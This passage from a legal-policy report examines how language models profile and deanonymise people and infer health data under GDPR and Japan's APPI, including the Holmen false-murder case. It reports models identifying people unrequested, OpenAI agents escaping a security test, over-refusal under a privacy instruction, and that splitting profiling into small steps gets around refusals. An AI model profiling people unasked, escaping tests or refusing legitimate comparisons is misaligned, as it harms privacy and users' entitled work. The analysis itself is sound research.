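Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built a system that starts with a little information about a person, searches, and uses each discovery to choose its next search. They ran it on 30 volunteers with varied occupations, and it found an average of 68 facts about each in about six minutes. The volunteers confirmed 92% of them. From one volunteer's posts about cafés and restaurants, the system worked out a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. In a related test on computer scientists, most of the facts concerned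 careers and online activity, so the study provides little evidence of how often such a system would discover an illness.

A pseudonym offers limited protection. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, removed identifying details from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News. A model with web search correctly named 226 of them and wrongly named 25, for one to four dollars per profile. These users had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave a similar system 40 search histories that AOL released in 2006, and could corroborate the names it gave for ten of them. Once a search history is linked to a name, every search about a symptom becomes information about that person's health.

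The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. Companies have since released stronger ones, which are probably better at such inferences.

### Clues and conclusions in the two laws

Under the CJEU's OT ruling, data from which someone can deduce a sensitive trait are sensitive too, so Novak's three remarks may already be health data when a crawler saves them. The ban also covers the trait that a model infers. KC and colleagues note that an inference that indirectly reveals someone's health can be special-category data even if the model repeats no existing record.

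In Japan, by contrast, the PPC's guidelines state that special care-required personal information does not include information that merely allows someone to guess a listed trait. Even skin colour counts only as a clue to race. This wording comes from a version of the guidelines with older article numbers, but the Japanese study of filters described the same exclusion in 2026. A developer may therefore collect Novak's three remarks without her consent.

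The exclusion does not obviously cover a chatbot's statement that she has HIV, which describes her medical history directly. But Article 20(2) of the APPI forbids *acquiring* such information, and it is unclear whether a company acquires what its own software infers. Japanese experts have discussed stricter rules for such inferences. The communications ministry's *第19回検討会における主な意見（プロファイリング）* summarises a debate about "information banks", companies that manage people's data for them. One member, Yamamoto, proposed a category of sensitive profiling that would include predictions of illness, political belief and criminal tendency, and acknowledged that it was broader than the APPI's definition. The group also considered banning some kinds of profiling altogether.

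### Who is responsible for an inference

KC and colleagues distinguish the company that made the model, the company that offers it to the public and the user who asks the question. If an employer pastes a job applicant's posts into a chatbot and asks whether the applicant is ill, the employer has chosen the purpose of the processing, so it is a controller under the GDPR and needs an Article 9 exception.

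A neighbour who asks out of curiosity is probably exempt, because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. But it does apply to companies that provide the means for such activities (recital 18), so the company running the chatbot cannot rely on the neighbour's exemption. A developer that has only published a model's weights has a better argument that it is not responsible for a particular query, because it neither receives the question nor produces the answer.

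Models sometimes make inferences that nobody requested. Ko and colleagues gave models two small invented tables, one of them anonymised, with exactly one person in both. Even when the user asked only for an ordinary business analysis, Claude 4.5 identified that person in 77% of the tests and GPT-5 in 13%. It would be unfair to hold users responsible for a purpose they did not have. In discussing OpenAI agents that escaped from a security test in July 2026, KC and colleagues argue that responsibility should shift to whoever set the agents' purposes and means, depending on what was foreseeable. Given results like those of Ko and colleagues, developers can hardly claim that they could not foresee unrequested identification.

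Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies each contribute a step. KC and colleagues imagine a cancer survivor who is legally entitled not to tell an insurer about a past diagnosis. A chatbot remembers an earlier conversation about the illness and helps fill in the insurer's form. Its draft doesn't mention cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a health-related career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. KC and colleagues consider each step lawful by itself, so a regulator that examined only one company might find nothing wrong.

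In Japan, the PPC's 2023 notice makes businesses responsible for what they enter into chatbots. They must check that entering personal information is necessary for their stated purpose. If a business enters personal data without consent and the chatbot's provider uses the data for training, or for anything else besides producing the answer, the business may be breaking the law.

### The false murder conviction of Arve Hjalmar Holmen

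Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the answer, he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But the answer correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number of his sons, and the age gap between them was about right.

noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to Datatilsynet, the data protection authority of Norway, where the GDPR also applies. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that its answers about Holmen were accurate. It also requested a temporary restriction on processing his data and suggested a fine.

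OpenAI replied that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT, according to BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. By then, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer described Holmen as a murderer, but noyb maintained that the false information was still in the system, according to Dawn (2025). It may not be, because a chatbot can produce a false claim that is not stored anywhere, as heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* explains. The developer can then block the claim but has nothing to delete. The Decoder found it unclear where the correct details came from or why ChatGPT invented the crime.

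Datatilsynet does not appear to have announced a decision. It may not be the right authority to decide, because the Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as an EU establishment a year before the complaint. noyb argued that the subsidiary had no real power over the model and that Norway could therefore act against the American company. The Rome court later annulled Italy's fine, which makes that argument harder to win, although the ruling does not bind Norway.

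An invented murder conviction can be Holmen's personal data even though it never happened, because the GDPR's definition of personal data does not require the information to be true. In Russmedia, the CJEU also treated a false claim about a woman's sex life as sensitive. If false statements fell outside the GDPR, people would have no right under it to correct them.

Article 10 restricts data about criminal convictions and may also cover false claims that someone was convicted. noyb relied only on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), which is simpler to apply because Holmen mainly has to show that the answer was wrong. A controller must keep personal data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Which steps are reasonable depends partly on the purpose for which the data is processed. Someone who asks who Holmen is needs an accurate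 answer, unlike a user writing a crime novel.

OpenAI warns users that its output may be inaccurate. noyb goes too far in treating this as an admission that the company cannot comply, because the accuracy principle requires only reasonable steps. But noyb is right that a warning does not correct false output. Holmen's greatest fear was that people would believe the story because they assumed there must be some truth behind it.

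The PPC relied more heavily on warnings. Its 2023 notice told users to consider the risk of inaccurate personal information when deciding how to use a chatbot, but it gave OpenAI no instruction about false answers. The APPI's accuracy rule, Article 22, requires businesses only to try to keep personal data accurate. It applies to data in a searchable database, so it may not cover a chatbot's invented answer.

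### How well the defences work

Web search reduces invention, as the change in ChatGPT's answer about Holmen suggests. Chen and colleagues asked models for information about 30 computer scientists. Without search, GPT-4o gave an average of nearly four facts per person, and none were correct. With search, 71% were correct. But search also gives a model scattered remarks from which it can infer an illness, so a developer that adds search to prevent invented diagnoses also makes it easier for the model to infer real ones.

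Refusals have been unreliable. In 2023 Staab and colleagues found that Google's models refused 10.7% of their requests, the highest rate of any company, and that these refusals often seemed to be prompted by other sensitive subjects in the comments. Chen and colleagues found that several models refused most requests about named people when they could not search the web, but all five models with ordinary web search answered every request. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request in its more thorough "deep research" mode.

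A developer can also add a standing instruction to protect privacy. Ko and colleagues tested one, with these results:

| User's request | Model | Person identified, without and with the instruction | Task completed, without and with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 87% → 77% |
| Ordinary analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 97% → 92% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | GPT-5 | 85% → 0% | 85% → 79% |
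| Find anyone who is in both tables | Claude 4.5 | 92% → 7% | 98% → 82% |
| Find a specified person | GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 87% → 82% |
| Find a specified person | Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 99% → 45% |

The instruction stopped nearly all identification, but Claude 4.5 then failed more than half of the tasks that specified a person. Ko and colleagues call this over-refusal, because it also prevented legitimate comparisons of the two tables.

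A similar instruction had almost no effect on the profiling system that Chen and colleagues built. The system divides the work into small steps, such as scoring a search result or extracting facts from a page, and no single step looks like an attempt to profile someone. Refusals may therefore stop casual users more often than determined investigators.

An output classifier, which checks the finished answer, could catch some of what refusals miss. There seem to be no published error rates for classifiers that detect sensitive facts about private people. The detectors tested on artificial records are a rough guide, and the best missed 23% of the most sensitive items. An advantage of classifiers is that they can work without establishing whether a claim is true or where it came from. A general rule against discussing a private person's health, which is the kind of rule the CNIL prefers over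 blacklists, would cover memorised, inferred and invented diagnoses. But it would also block a fair summary of a web page on which a named volunteer describes living with HIV.

### Complying when the training data are clean

A developer that runs its own chatbot can plausibly satisfy the accuracy principle by having the system search before it answers questions about people, withholding serious claims that no source supports, and responding properly to complaints like Holmen's. A generic reply, such as the one noyb says Holmen received, would not be enough.

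Article 9 is harder to satisfy because it makes no allowance for reasonable effort. If the chatbot infers Novak's illness for a curious neighbour, the company has processed health data, and a low error rate does not exempt it. The company would need a court to extend the lenient reading of the search-engine ruling to a statement its own system composed. The EU's proposed exception might not help either, because it was designed for leftover data that a developer can find in a dataset or a model, and a diagnosis inferred during a conversation is in neither.

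Japanese law is easier to comply with here, because a developer can collect the clues and might not be "acquiring" the conclusion. A business that asks the model about Novak's health and keeps the answer faces a greater risk.

Developers that publish their weights have the least control. Anyone who downloads the model can connect it to a search engine, leave out the privacy instruction and run it without a classifier.
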